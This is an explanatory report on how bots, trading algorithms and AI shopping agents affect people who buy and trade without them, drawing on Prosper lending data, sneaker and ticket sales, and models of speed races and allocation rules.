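# When buyers and traders with AI agents compete against people without them

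## Assisted and unassisted buyers, and how markets share out goods

In many online markets, people who leave some or all of their searching, ordering and haggling to software now compete with people who do it by hand for the same loans, tickets, shoes and shares. How well the people without software do depends partly on what the software can do, and a good deal on the market's rule for deciding who gets what.

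Prosper, an American website for personal loans, is an early example. A borrower requests a sum, Prosper sets the interest rate, and investors contribute as little as $25 each. The listing closes to other investors once it has raised enough money. On March 11, 2013, Prosper upgraded its API, the channel through which outside programs read listings and place orders. The new version responded faster and supplied about 460 more items of data. Wang and Overby (2020), in *How Does Algorithmic Trading Influence Investor Participation in Peer-to-Peer Online Lending Markets?*, found that by the end of that month investors were filling about 10% of loans within 60 seconds of listing and 30% within ten minutes. For the fastest-filling loans, investors had less than a minute to weigh the borrower's income, debts and credit record against the interest rate. Wang and Overby could not see which investors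 used programs, so they inferred it from the speed, since a person is unlikely to read and decide that fast.

Funding times kept falling. In 2016, the median loan took 3.75 seconds to fund in the pool where institutions picked their own loans and 44 hours in the separate pool for small investors, according to a draft of *Reintermediation in FinTech* (Balyuk and Davydenko, 2018).

### Who counts as assisted

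A bot is a program that carries out fixed steps, such as filling in a checkout form, faster or more often than a person can. An AI agent is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and chooses its own steps toward a goal its user has set. Prosper's fast investors probably used trading algorithms, which apply set rules or a statistical model to incoming data and buy whatever qualifies.

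An agent acts for a person or firm called its principal. The term comes from economics, where theorists have long studied how a principal should delegate decisions to someone whose aims or information differ from the principal's own. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI agents because these agents are delegates rather than tools, so a user can send out many at once and they can compete directly with one another.

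In October 2026, Alex Wennerberg, a 33-year-old software engineer, was trying out Instinct, an invitation-only AI assistant, when more than 20 new listings went up on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay took this for a break-in, removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026), which adds that millions of people already use AI agents. Some shops accept agents and others, including Amazon, block them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports. Cheq, a company that verifies AI shopping agents, counted a hundredfold rise in their traffic over 45 days. Cheq has an interest in the number, and the rise began from a very low level. Angelo's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026) notes that agents were still a small fraction of total traffic.

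Assisted participants delegate buying, selling or bargaining to a bot, a trading algorithm or an AI agent, while unassisted participants act by hand. People who take an assistant's advice but still click every button themselves are harder to classify. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) suggests that they belong near the assisted end. It simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers. Customers without an assistant cancelled an unwanted add-on in time on 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could only advise, the figure was 93%, and with one that could cancel the add-on itself, 97%. Real customers may be worse at following advice than simulated ones, which read the small print far more often than people do.

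Assisted buyers include individuals as well as institutions. Prosper gave small investors automatic tools too, and by 2019 nearly half of the smallest loans in their pool filled within three minutes of listing.

### Four ways of losing out

Crowding out means that unassisted participants get fewer goods, worse goods or worse terms, or leave the market, because assisted ones are present. If 1,000 people want 100 pairs of shoes, at least 900 will go without whether or not anyone uses a bot. Only losses beyond that count as crowding out, so measuring it requires an estimate of how the same market would have turned out without the software.

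The most obvious way for a buyer to lose out is to get nothing. In Future Nexus' *How to make sure you never miss another loan on Prosper*, an individual lender describes a loan that got its first investor at 9:08 a.m. and closed at 9:57, when the site's largest investor bought the rest of it. Other small lenders who did not log in during those 49 minutes missed it.

A lender who misses the best loans can usually find others, but ends up with worse ones. This is adverse selection, in which the slower or less informed party gets the deals that faster or better informed parties declined. Prosper's records give unusually direct evidence of this, because for some years the site offered small investors loans that institutions had rejected, and labeled them as rejects. Small investors still funded 80% of them. Balyuk and Davydenko (2024), in the published version of *Reintermediation in FinTech*,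 found that these loans returned 1.4 percentage points less than the other loans in the small investors' pool.

Worse terms means paying more for the same thing. Suppose a car-rental firm keeps its daily rate low and earns about $10 per customer from an add-on that it selects by default. If half the customers get assistants that cancel the add-on, the firm has to raise the daily rate by $5 to break even, and customers without an assistant pay both the higher rate and the add-on. This calculation, from Huang and Xiao, is sound but leaves out sellers' other responses. In their simulation, sellers raised the rate but also cut their fees, and unassisted customers' spending rose by $0.38 a day, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

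Finally, unassisted participants may leave. If skilled lenders keep taking the best loans, the average quality of the rest drops, and at some point lenders who cannot tell a good loan from a bad one do better to keep their money elsewhere. Balyuk and Davydenko take this argument from a 2019 model by Vallee and Zeng. Leaving is hard to observe from outside. Prosper was built for small investors, but they supplied only 8.2% of the money on the site between 2013 and 2019. Their share would also have fallen if institutions had added money and no small investors had left.

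### Where the advantage comes from

The Prosper timings are about speed. Speed pays only where being early pays, and some markets do not reward it at all.

Buyers and traders can also gain from better judgement, without being fast. After Hurricane Irma struck in September 2017, institutions that chose their own loans on Prosper turned down borrowers from the affected areas much more often than before. Prosper's credit model took no account of where borrowers lived, so investors who relied on it went on funding those loans as often as before. But an AI agent does not necessarily have good judgement, and people with a poor agent may do worse than people without one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had AI agents choose from a page of products 1,000 times per category, shuffling the products' positions each time, and found that the products they chose depended on the model.

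A program can also give one person many identities. A buyer who opens 100 accounts gets 100 places in any system that allots places by person, and gets around per-person limits, such as four tickets each. This differs from running many agents, which Sharp and colleagues list under "quantity" as a separate source of advantage. Ten agents can search ten shops at once under one real name, while false identities help only because the seller mistakes one person for several.

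### Sharing out 100 pairs of shoes

How much each of these advantages is worth depends on the allocation rule, the way a market decides who gets a good. Engineers have written standards that let an AI agent reach a service, pay for things and prove its identity. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that none of these standards determines who gets an item that many agents want. For now, whoever runs the market decides this.

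Take a company with 100 pairs of shoes to sell at $150 each, and 1,000 people who each want one pair.

In a sneaker lottery, people enter during a set period and the company draws 100 winners. If 1,000 people enter, each has a 10% chance. If someone then uses a bot to submit 1,000 extra entries under invented names, the chance per entry falls to 100 in 2,000, or 5%, and the bot's owner can expect to win about 50 pairs. The bot's advantage comes entirely from the false identities, since an entry in the last minute counts as much as one in the first. If the company finds and deletes half of the false entries, an honest entrant's chance rises to 100 in 1,500, or about 6.7%. A strictly enforced limit of one entry per person restores it to 10%. Sneaker sellers, including Nike, have had reason to count the bot entries in their own launches.

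First come, first served is much harsher on people without bots. Suppose a person needs a minute to check out and a bot needs two seconds. Bots can take all 100 pairs before the quickest person has finished typing an address, and everyone else's chance falls from 10% to zero. A limit of one pair per person does not help if 100 bot owners turn up, or one owner with 100 accounts. Even without bots, the rule favours people who are free at the hour of the sale and have a good connection, so the 10% was only an average. The rule also encourages a speed race, in which buyers spend money on being first to win a larger share without increasing the supply. A two-second bot loses to a one-second bot, which in turn loses to a half-second bot.

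An auction allocates goods by price. Suppose the 1,000 people value the shoes at $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000, and each sends in a sealed bid for that amount. The 100 highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid, $900. Nobody opens the bids before the deadline, so bidding faster doesn't help. Someone who wants one pair also gains nothing from a second bid under another name. The drawback is that people who would happily have paid $150, or $800, have no chance, and people win partly because they have more money.

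The same figures explain why bots turn up at lotteries and queues in the first place. A pair that costs $150 in the shop should resell for about $900, so the 100 pairs carry a prize of about $75,000 for whoever can get hold of them. An auction pays that sum to the shoe company. (Auctions that run in the open and stop at a fixed second bring speed back, because a bot can bid at the last moment and leave nobody time to answer.)

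The company could instead bargain over each pair, which would make judgement matter much more than speed. Delegation can help a bargainer even without superior skill, because a buyer whose agent has firm orders to stop at $150 is hard to talk up to $160. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling. Skill still matters when both sides use agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI buyers negotiate with AI sellers. Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid roughly 2% more than buyers did when both agents were strong.

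Stock exchanges mostly use a continuous order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell in which a new order trades at once if it meets an existing one. If the shoes trade this way after the launch, an owner might offer a pair at $850 just before news breaks that the company has stopped making the model, making the pair worth $950. A fast program accepts the offer before the owner can withdraw it. This is adverse selection again, but this time it hurts a slow seller, whose offers are accepted just when they are out of date.

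Whoever runs a market can change how it shares out goods, as Prosper did. Until December 2010, lenders bid against one another in auctions. Prosper then began to set the interest rate itself, so lenders competed to be first. The one-minute loans of March 2013 date from this period. In April 2013 Prosper added a separate pool for institutions. It now assigns each new loan to a pool at random, so small lenders no longer race institutions for the same new listing.

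### Goods sold once and goods traded repeatedly

A Prosper loan, a concert ticket and a pair of limited-release shoes each go on sale once, while shares change hands over and over. Wang and Overby point out that slow investors therefore have a chance in the stock market that they lack in lending, since anyone who misses a share can nearly always buy an identical one a moment later. On a lending site, by contrast, programs could in principle take every loan.

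Any loss to a slow investor in shares therefore comes from slightly worse prices, perhaps by a cent on a $50 share, over many trades. There may be no loss, because fast programs also post offers that other people can accept, and Wang and Overby cite research in which algorithmic trading made shares easier to buy and sell.

Researchers therefore measure different things in the two kinds of market. For loans, tickets and shoes, they look at who got the goods, how quickly, and how good the goods turned out to be. For shares, they have records of individual trades and measure costs in small fractions of the price. They can learn almost nothing about ticket buyers from a finding that slow traders lose very little on the stock exchange.

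Resale complicates the division. A person who misses the shoes at $150 and then buys a pair from a bot's owner for $900 still gets the shoes. The shop's records would show this person getting nothing, while the resale records would show a purchase at $750 above the shop's price.

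## What economic theory predicts

Economists have two main reasons to expect participants with AI agents to hurt those without them: adverse selection, and speed races that use up much of the value the market could provide.

### Picking over the loans

Suppose a lending site has 100 loans, of which 50 will return 8% and 50 will return 2%. A person who cannot tell them apart and chooses at random earns 5% on average. If algorithms can tell them apart and take 40 of the good loans before anyone else looks, 10 good loans and 50 bad ones remain, and the person choosing at random earns 3% on average.

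The 100 loans return as much in total as before, so the algorithms gain what the other lenders lose. The algorithms earn 8% on their 40 loans, three percentage points more than the 5% they would have earned by chance, and the other lenders earn 3% on their 60, two points less than 5%.

Speed alone would not lower the average return on the loans left to slow lenders. If the algorithms took the first 40 loans to appear, good or bad, slow lenders would have fewer loans to choose from, but the remaining 60 would still return 5% on average.

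The market as a whole starts to lose when the other lenders stop lending. If a savings account pays 4%, they do better putting their money there once algorithms have taken more than 25 of the good loans. In the example, 60 borrowers, ten of them good risks, would then find no lender unless they offered a higher rate.

### Racing for shoes

In the speed race, 1,000 people each want one of the 100 pairs of shoes at the shop described earlier. The shop sells first come, first served, and each person values a pair at $100 more than its price. An agent costs $8 and always beats a person shopping by hand.

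If nobody has an agent, each buyer has a one-in-ten chance of gaining $100, which is worth $10. If only one buyer hires an agent, that buyer is sure of a pair and gains $92 after the $8 fee. If all the others have agents, a buyer without one gets nothing, while a buyer with one has a one-in-ten chance, worth $2 after the fee. Hiring is also the better choice at every point in between, because a person shopping by hand has no chance once 100 others have agents. So each buyer does best to hire an agent whatever the others do. But when all 1,000 do so, each expects $2 instead of $10, and $8,000 of the $10,000 total gain is spent on agents. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

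If an agent costs $12, hiring one stops being worthwhile once about 833 buyers have one, since $10,000 shared among 833 people is about $12 each. The fees then use up the whole gain, so the 833 break even and the other 167 lose the $10 they could have expected. At $1, everyone hires an agent and expects $9, and if agents were free, the race would amount to a lottery with no entry fee. Cheap agents do little harm in this example if everyone can get one, but a buyer who can't has no chance at any of these prices.

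Some of the $8,000 may not be waste. If an agent costs its maker a few cents to run, most of the fee is profit, which is simply transferred from the owner to the maker. An agent that saves its owner an hour of refreshing a web page might also be worth $8 even when it wins nothing.

### Fast and slow traders

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models a share market in which financial institutions decide whether to pay for speed. Fast institutions find good offers more reliably, which lets more useful trades happen. They also profit at slow institutions' expense by seeing market information first. Because institutions ignore that harm, they buy too much speed.

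The 2011 draft, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, includes the derivation and illustrative values, which are converted to dollars here. A share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal odds. Each institution also has a private reason to buy or sell the share, such as a tax rule, and that reason is worth $0.90. Slow institutions have a 90% chance of finding someone to trade with. Fast ones always find someone, and they know before trading whether the share is worth $99 or $101. Dealers don't know, so they set prices at which they expect to break even.

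If everyone is slow, shares trade at $100 and each institution expects to gain $0.81. The first institution to become fast expects $1.00. When half of them are fast, a buy order is more likely to come from someone who knows the share is worth $101, so dealers charge $100.36. Slow institutions now expect $0.49 and fast ones $0.77. Once about 94% are fast, dealers charge $101 and slow institutions stop trading. If all are fast, each expects $0.45 before paying for its equipment, because an institution then trades only when its news and its private reason for trading agree. Everyone would be better off if all stayed slow, but an institution that stayed slow while the others were fast would gain nothing.

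In this model, small institutions stay slow because speed costs the same whether a firm uses it in one market or in ten. Suppose it costs $2. When half the institutions are fast, speed earns a firm an extra $0.28 per market, which covers the cost for a firm that trades in eight markets but not for one that trades in seven. Small firms end up slow even though everyone faces the same price, which is the condition under which defenders of fast trading have argued that it is fair: anyone can rent the fastest connections at the same price.

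Institutions can also become fast simply because others are. The gap between fast and slow institutions is about $0.19 per market when 20% are fast and $0.47 when 90% are. For one set of values, the draft finds that the share of fast institutions could persist at 0%, 28.5% or 100%.

A worse outcome is also always possible. If dealers expect only informed institutions to buy, they charge $101 from the start, slow institutions stay away, and the dealers turn out to be right. Biais and colleagues set this outcome aside whenever another is better for everyone, which is a reasonable but optimistic choice.

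Speed can also be harmless. If institutions' private reasons for trading were worth $2 rather than $0.90, they would outweigh any news about the share. Institutions could then all buy or sell at $100 according to those reasons, and speed would only help them find someone to trade with.

#### A ban, separate markets or a tax

A ban on fast trading protects slow institutions but gives up the main benefit of speed, which is finding trading partners more often. Suppose slow institutions found a partner only 30% of the time. Each institution would expect to gain $0.27 in an all-slow market and $0.45, before costs, in an all-fast one. If fast institutions had a separate market, slow ones would therefore be no worse off than under a ban, and firms that value speed at more than it costs would gain. Biais and colleagues conclude that offering both kinds of market is better than a ban. In their 2015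 analysis, a single market with a tax on investment in speed is better still, because the tax makes each firm pay for the harm it does to others.

The draft gave more support to separate markets. It argued that slow traders would choose a market closed to fast ones and that this would restore the best outcome. The order of the top two remedies therefore seems to depend on details of the model. It also depends on adding everyone's gains together, and the tax compensates slow traders only if they receive the revenue. A tax on speed must also be based on something measurable. The draft suggests taxing the rental of space next to an exchange's computers, or using the ratio of cancelled to completed orders to identify fast traders.

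### Races on public news

Ordinary investors can lose from a race even if nobody has private information. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed this in a 2015 model, which *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes as another prisoner's dilemma. News reaches every trading firm at the same moment and makes an offer already on the exchange out of date, like the $850 offer for the shoes. The firm that posted the offer tries to withdraw it while the other firms try to accept it, and the exchange handles their messages one at a time. With ten equally fast firms, the one that posted the offer loses the race nine times out of ten.

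Firms recover this loss from their other customers. Suppose news moves the price by 10 cents once for every nine trades by ordinary investors, and firms charge each investor one cent more than the share is worth. After good news, whoever grabs an out-of-date offer gains 9 cents. The firm that posted it loses 8.1 cents on average. It also gives up the 0.9 cents it could have expected to make as one of ten firms racing for someone else's offer. Posting offers is therefore worthwhile only if it brings in 9 cents, which is what the nine investors pay in total. If only four investors traded between news events, each would have to pay two cents.

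The racing firms don't keep the money, because they spend it on being faster. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. In the model, this extra speed neither helps nor hurts investors, because the firms still compete for the same 9 cents on each piece of news, however fast they become.

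These races happen because the exchange processes orders continuously and serves whoever arrives first, so the three economists proposed running auctions at short intervals instead. Researchers have since measured such races on the London Stock Exchange.

### Why cheap tickets attract bots

Concert sellers, unlike sellers on a stock exchange, often want the price to be below what buyers would pay. In *How to Get Rid of Ticket Bots?*, Courty, an economist at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes artists who keep prices down so that fans of any income can attend. As with the $150 shoes, the low price leaves a profit for resellers, which attracts bots. Courty calls this the "fair price ticketing curse".

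Artists underpriced tickets long before there were bots. A speaker interviewed for the American Economic Association said that fans used to get most of the benefit of these low prices, but brokers have gotten much more of it since bots and online resale arrived. Courty likewise attributes this shift to a steep fall in the cost of getting and reselling tickets.

It's less obvious that bots give the seats to the wrong people. *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (Fu, 2023) gives an example with three seats and six buyers, who arrive in turn and would pay at most $35, $15, $40, $20, $25 and $20. At a price of $20, first come, first served gives the seats to the buyers who would pay $35, $40 and $20. An auction gives them to the buyers who would pay $35, $40 and $25, and charges each of them $25. The auction's winners value the seats $5 more in total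 but pay the seller $15 more, so buyers as a group are $10 worse off.

Suppose a broker's bot buys all three seats at $20 and resells them at $25. The same people get in and pay the same price as under the auction. The only difference is that the extra $15, less the cost of the bot, goes to the broker instead of the artist. By economists' usual measure, this is better than first come, first served by hand if the bot cost less than $5, but it is worse for the fans and defeats the artist's purpose.

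One way to remove the profit from reselling tickets is to sell them at the market price. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, found that when Ticketmaster auctioned tickets, resale profits disappeared on average. However, the auctions did not catch on.

Courty proposes a system for artists who want to keep prices low. They would hold a lottery, put a name on each ticket and check identification at the door. People who couldn't come would return their tickets, and the organiser would offer those tickets, at face value or less, to randomly chosen fans who had lost in the lottery. The choice has to be random because otherwise a ticket holder could take a payment on the side and return the ticket for a particular person. Under these rules, bot owners would have no tickets to resell. According to a summary of his paper by CultureCase (2025), a King's College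 London website, he prefers this system both to an open resale market and to a complete ban on resale, which leaves seats empty when people fall ill. Most fans of a very popular act would still miss out, because the number of seats would not change.

### When one applicant can pose as many

Some sellers can't identify their customers. A company that rents out computer time, for example, may deal only with programs and not know how many of them belong to the same customer. Odahara (2026), in *Reversing Reserve Logic*, asks how such a seller could still favour the people it wants to serve.

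His answer uses deposits. Suppose two fans each value a single free ticket at $150. The most each can deposit is equally likely to be any amount up to $100. A bot operator values the ticket at $95, can deposit the full $100, and can open any number of accounts. The organiser ignores the number of accounts and looks at each deposit and its strongest rival.

With these values, Odahara's rule treats an account that leads with $100 as follows:

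- If the next-highest deposit is below about $54, the leader gets the ticket and the deposit back.
- If it is between $54 and $86, the leader gets the ticket but loses the deposit.
- If it is above $86, the leader loses the deposit and nobody gets the ticket.

The seemingly perverse last case exists because a high runner-up deposit is a sign that the leader is a bot. When a fan leads, only one other fan can be the runner-up, but when a bot leads, two fans are behind it, and the larger of two deposits tends to be higher than a single one. The cut-offs are set so that a bot operator expects to make zero profit, whatever it deposits. Extra accounts don't help either, because they can only raise the runner-up's deposit. In the shoe lottery, by contrast, 1,000 fake entrants won half of the shoes.

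With these numbers, the ticket goes to waste about 3% of the time. Fans are still about 4.7% better off than under the best rule that always gives the ticket to the fan with the highest deposit, because the organiser keeps less of their money.

The rule favours fans with more cash to put down, who may want the ticket no more than anyone else. A bot operator who expects to make nothing is indifferent between entering and staying out, unless opening accounts costs something. Resale makes matters worse, because an operator who can resell to fans will value the ticket nearly as highly as they do. If the operator valued it at $140, the organiser would have to withhold the ticket from a $100 leader whenever the runner-up was above about $66. The organiser would also probably find it hard to explain to a fan that she lost both her ticket and her deposit because somebody else's deposit was so large.

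### How unassisted participants could gain

Foucault and Moinas (2018) survey research on trading speed in *Is Trading Fast Dangerous?* and conclude that its net effect is ambiguous. Faster trading worsens adverse selection, but it also increases competition among the firms that post offers and lets people complete useful trades sooner.

Competition between fast trading firms is the most likely way for a slow trader to benefit. Suppose human dealers had to charge three cents a share to cover their costs, and automated dealers need only one. Even if the speed race adds another cent, investors pay two cents instead of three. The race is still wasteful, because investors would pay one cent without it. So whether fast traders have harmed slow ones depends on whether the comparison is with human dealers or with the same machines under a rule that doesn't reward racing.

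The draft by Biais and colleagues could not have found this benefit because it assumes that dealers already compete perfectly. In their model, the institutions that paid for speed get the useful trades it makes possible. As more institutions become fast, the remaining slow ones never gain and often lose, even when the total gain rises.

A larger market can also help people without algorithms, but only if the algorithms' lending grows more slowly than the market. Suppose the money that algorithms bring to the lending site attracts another 100 borrowers, half of them good risks, while the algorithms still take only 40 good loans. A person choosing at random among the other 160 earns 4.25%, up from 3% and enough to beat the savings account. If the algorithms take 80 good loans from the larger pool, the return falls back to 3%.

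Neither benefit carries over easily to a concert with a fixed number of seats, where any gain has to come from saving people's time or from reselling tickets to people who want them more.

### When each prediction should hold

Adverse selection should appear where goods differ in quality, assisted buyers judge quality better than others, and prices don't already reflect the differences. In lending, the loans that algorithms leave behind should then perform worse than the ones they take. If the remaining loans perform just as well, the algorithms' only advantage is speed, and slower lenders have fewer loans to choose from, but of the same quality. Unskilled lenders should leave the market only when their returns fall below what they could earn elsewhere.

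Buyers race for goods only when the rules reward being early and the price is below what buyers would pay. Spending on bots should then rise without any more goods reaching buyers. That spending should collapse if the seller switches to a lottery and can enforce one entry per person. If bots are just as common after such a switch, they must be winning in some other way, most likely by entering under false names.

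Races to trade on public news should cost ordinary investors a little on every trade. The cost should be higher for shares whose prices jump often relative to how often ordinary investors trade them. Faster technology should not reduce it.

Ticket bots should be common where tickets resell for well above face value and can be transferred freely. They should be rare where the original price is already close to what buyers are willing to pay, or where the organiser checks names at the door and controls returns.

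Unassisted traders are most likely to benefit when goods trade repeatedly or new sellers can join the market. The measure of benefit is what unassisted traders themselves pay or earn, because a market-wide average includes faster traders' trades and can improve even while unassisted traders lose.

The divide between large and small participants should depend on fixed costs. A cable or a rack of computers beside an exchange is profitable only for firms that trade a great deal. An AI agent that anyone can rent for a few dollars should narrow the divide, unless better agents cost much more and win more often.

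## Natural experiments in loans, houses and online auctions

Researchers can rarely switch bots on and off in a real market. To learn how bots affect people who don't have them, they look for a change they did not arrange, such as a new rule, that made bots easier to use. Economists call an outside change like this a natural experiment, and it lets researchers compare the market before and after, or one part of the market with another. Prosper's upgrade of March 2013 suits the question well because people and bots were competing for the same loans and the upgrade helped only the bots. The loan records don't cover what people do after they lose, but studies of houses and eBay auctions do.

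### Prosper before and after the upgrade

Few investors used Prosper's API before March 11, 2013, when a new version came out that was faster, easier to write software for, and open to tools built by other companies. Wang and Overby studied about 2,600 loans, treating February as the month before the change and March as the month after. They ranked each month's loans by how long they took to fund, and compared the fastest fifth, which they call "flash" loans, with the slowest fifth, the "leftover" loans.

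The researchers measured how much the fastest fifth of loans changed, subtracted the change in the slowest fifth, and attributed the rest to the upgrade. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps rule out other explanations. If more money had arrived on Prosper in March, for example, slow loans would have filled faster too. The researchers also adjusted for the interest rate, the size of the loan and the borrower's income, debts and credit history.

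By this measure, the upgrade cut the funding time of the fastest fifth of loans by 95.8%, which would reduce their average from 4,032 seconds, a little over an hour, to less than three minutes. The number of investors per loan fell by 93.7%, from an average of 40 to two or three, each putting in about 17 times as much as before. The effects were smaller for the middle three-fifths of loans, which filled 62.7% faster with 34.2% fewer investors.

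Someone who checks the site over breakfast has a fair chance of putting $25 into a loan that stays open for an hour, but not into one that closes in three minutes, unless they happen to be looking at the right moment.

The 37 are places in a loan, not people turned away from Prosper. One small lender could lose a place in dozens of loans and still lend the money elsewhere on the site. The figure is also rough, because Wang and Overby take percentages from a calculation on logarithms, which describes a typical loan, and apply them to a simple average. Suppose ten loans have 40 investors each, and a single investor then funds nine of them entirely. The simple average falls by 88%, but the logarithmic one falls by 96%.

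A sudden inflow of institutional money, rather than software, could have produced the same pattern. To check, Wang and Overby repeated the comparison around May 2011, when a large institution committed $150 million to Prosper. The fastest loans did not fill significantly faster after that, and their number of investors fell by only 15.0%. But the two-month comparison covers about 2,800 loans, worth perhaps $25 million in total, so the institution could have spent only a small part of its $150 million in that time. The check rules out the announcement of new money as an explanation, but not a sudden inflow.

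### Problems with the comparison

The biggest weakness is that the groups are defined by speed, which the upgrade also changed. Suppose that five loans in February take one, two, three, four and five hours to fund. In March there are five similar loans, and a program takes the one that would have needed three hours and funds it in ten seconds. The fastest loan of the month now takes ten seconds instead of an hour, while the slowest still takes five hours. A researcher who compares the fastest and slowest loans will conclude that the upgrade made fast loans much faster. But the loan that would have been fastest still takes an hour and is still open to small lenders, and the loan they lost came from the middle of the range.

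So the 95.8% measures how far the fast end of the market moved away from the slow end, not whether programs took the loans that used to fill fastest. For a small lender, the difference matters mainly if those loans were also the best ones. Grouping the loans by something fixed before anyone could invest, such as Prosper's credit grade, would have avoided the problem.

The drop in investors per loan also adds little evidence beyond the speed at which loans fill. People lending $25 at a time can fill a $9,000 loan in three minutes only if hundreds of them arrive at once, so a loan that fills that fast nearly always has a few large investors.

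The slowest fifth is also an imperfect comparison group, as Wang and Overby concede, because those loans filled faster in March too, by about 26%. They argue that if the upgrade pushed every group in the same direction, subtracting this change makes their estimate too small. That seems right, but the difference is minor, since without the subtraction the fastest fifth would show a fall of about 97% instead of 95.8%. It's also possible that small lenders shut out of the fast loans moved to the slow ones and filled them sooner, in which case the change in the slowest fifth is itself a sign of crowding out.

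The records also don't show who used a program. An institution's employee could in principle fund whole loans by hand within three minutes of listing. This objection is weaker than the others, because about a tenth of loans were filling within a minute by the end of March, and it is hard to see why employees would have become so much quicker just after a software upgrade.

Some of the fall from 40 investors to two or three may also come from Prosper's trial of a separate pool for institutions, and not from faster software, if the trial overlapped with February and March. One buyer normally takes a whole loan in that pool. Balyuk and Davydenko found that the number of data items Prosper gave investors jumped from 89 to 558 in December 2012, just before the trial began. That increase of 469 is very close to the 460 or so items that Wang and Overby credit to the March upgrade. If the same information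 was already available in December, the upgrade mostly changed how easily a program could fetch and act on it.

Wang and Overby's daily figures are the best answer to this objection. The fastest loans sped up sharply after March 11 while the slowest hardly changed, and a trial that began in some other week would not produce a break on that date. The upgrade very probably let programs take a large share of loans before people could reach them. The exact percentages are much less certain, and they cover about three weeks, too short a time for small lenders to adopt their own tools or give up. Prosper then changed the rules in April.

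### Were the remaining loans worse?

As in the earlier example of 100 good and bad loans, the loans left behind should have been worse only if programs judged loans better than people did, not just faster. There is reason to expect that they did, because Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) found in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, using Prosper's records, that a machine-learning model predicted which borrowers would default more accurately than the crowd of investors did.

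Wang and Overby looked for this and found that, after the upgrade, the fastest fifth of loans showed no significant improvement over the slowest fifth in returns or defaults. But their estimate is too imprecise to settle much. They estimate that the fastest loans' annual return improved by 1.5 percentage points relative to the slowest, with a margin of error from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 5.4. Prosper loans returned about 5% on average in those years, so the test could have missed a doubling of returns.

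They explain the missing gain by arguing that the fastest loans had always been better. Over 2013 as a whole, the fastest fifth returned 1.5 points more than the slowest and defaulted 2.8 points less often. But most of 2013 came after the upgrade, and in February, just before it, the two groups' returns were almost identical. The February figures are imprecise, but the evidence that the fastest loans were always better is thin, and the gap may have opened only when programs got better access.

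In the 2013 figures, the middle three-fifths of loans beat the slowest fifth by 1.5 points, the same margin as the fastest loans. So the early investors weren't finding the very best loans. Instead, investors of all kinds seem to have avoided the worst ones, which then stayed on the site until somebody took them.

Wang and Overby could not see how much money manual lenders invested, so their closest measure of ordinary lenders' results is the number of what they call "crowd" loans. They used two separate definitions, loans in which the average investor put in less than $100 and loans with more than 100 investors. By both definitions, there were more crowd loans per day after the upgrade, but they made up a smaller share of all loans. This can happen when the total number of loans grows faster than the number of crowd loans.

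They take the rising number as a sign that growth made room for people to keep lending. The chance that a listing would be funded did rise after the upgrade, from 84.7% to about 88.1%, a relative increase of 4.0%. But this before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it would also capture any other changes in those weeks. The increase is also small. Out of 1,000 listings, 34 more would become loans, while the fastest-funded fifth of loans, from which small lenders had largely vanished, would number more than 170.

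Crowd loans are a blunt measure for another reason. A $9,000 loan with 40 investors works out at $225 each, so the typical fast loan in February would not have counted as a crowd loan under either definition. When 37 of its investors disappeared, the number of crowd loans stayed the same. The figures meant to show whether small lenders could carry on therefore miss their loss of access to those loans.

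The quality of crowd loans is more worrying. Before the upgrade, a loan whose average investor put in less than $100 returned about one percentage point less per year than other loans. Afterwards the gap grew by another 1.2 points, so $1,000 in such loans would earn roughly $22 a year less than $1,000 in the others, up from $10. The widening appears when crowd loans are defined by the average amount invested, but not in a comparison based on the number of investors. This result fits the prediction of adverse selection but isn't strong enough to confirm it.

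### After Prosper separated the investors

After Prosper gave institutions their own pool in April 2013, they kept competing with one another on speed. According to an early draft by Balyuk and Davydenko, the median time to fund a loan in the pool where institutions chose for themselves fell from 12 seconds in 2013 to 10, then 8, and reached 3.75 seconds in 2016. In the small lenders' pool, the median rose from just over an hour in 2013 to 44 hours in 2016, then fell to 7.4 hours in 2018. A person choosing loans by hand in 2016 had more time to think than at almost any point since Prosper began setting the interest rates.

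Having time is of little use if the platform sends the good loans elsewhere. Balyuk and Davydenko tested whether Prosper assigns loans to pools at random, and found no sign of favouritism among loans with the same credit rating. Chiu, Wolfe and Yoo (2021) point out that one might expect lending platforms to play favourites, because banks selling a company's first shares to the public often favour investors with a lot of money or useful private information, to keep them coming back.

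Prosper still decides how many loans of each rating go to each pool, based on its estimate of demand. Between 2013 and 2019, small lenders supplied 21.7% of the money for the riskiest category of loans, but only 6.7% for loans in the middle of the range. Perhaps they wanted the riskiest loans for their high interest rates, about 31%, but it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the difference came from what they wanted and how much from what Prosper offered them.

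The clearest remaining link between the pools was the practice, described earlier, of offering small lenders the loans that institutions had turned down. From 2013 on, these loans made up 13.1% of the small lenders' pool and returned 1.4 percentage points less than the rest. A lender who spread money evenly across the pool would therefore have earned about 0.18 points less than one who avoided these loans, or $1.80 less a year on $1,000. Since 2017 they have made up less than 1% of the pool, and the loss has almost disappeared.

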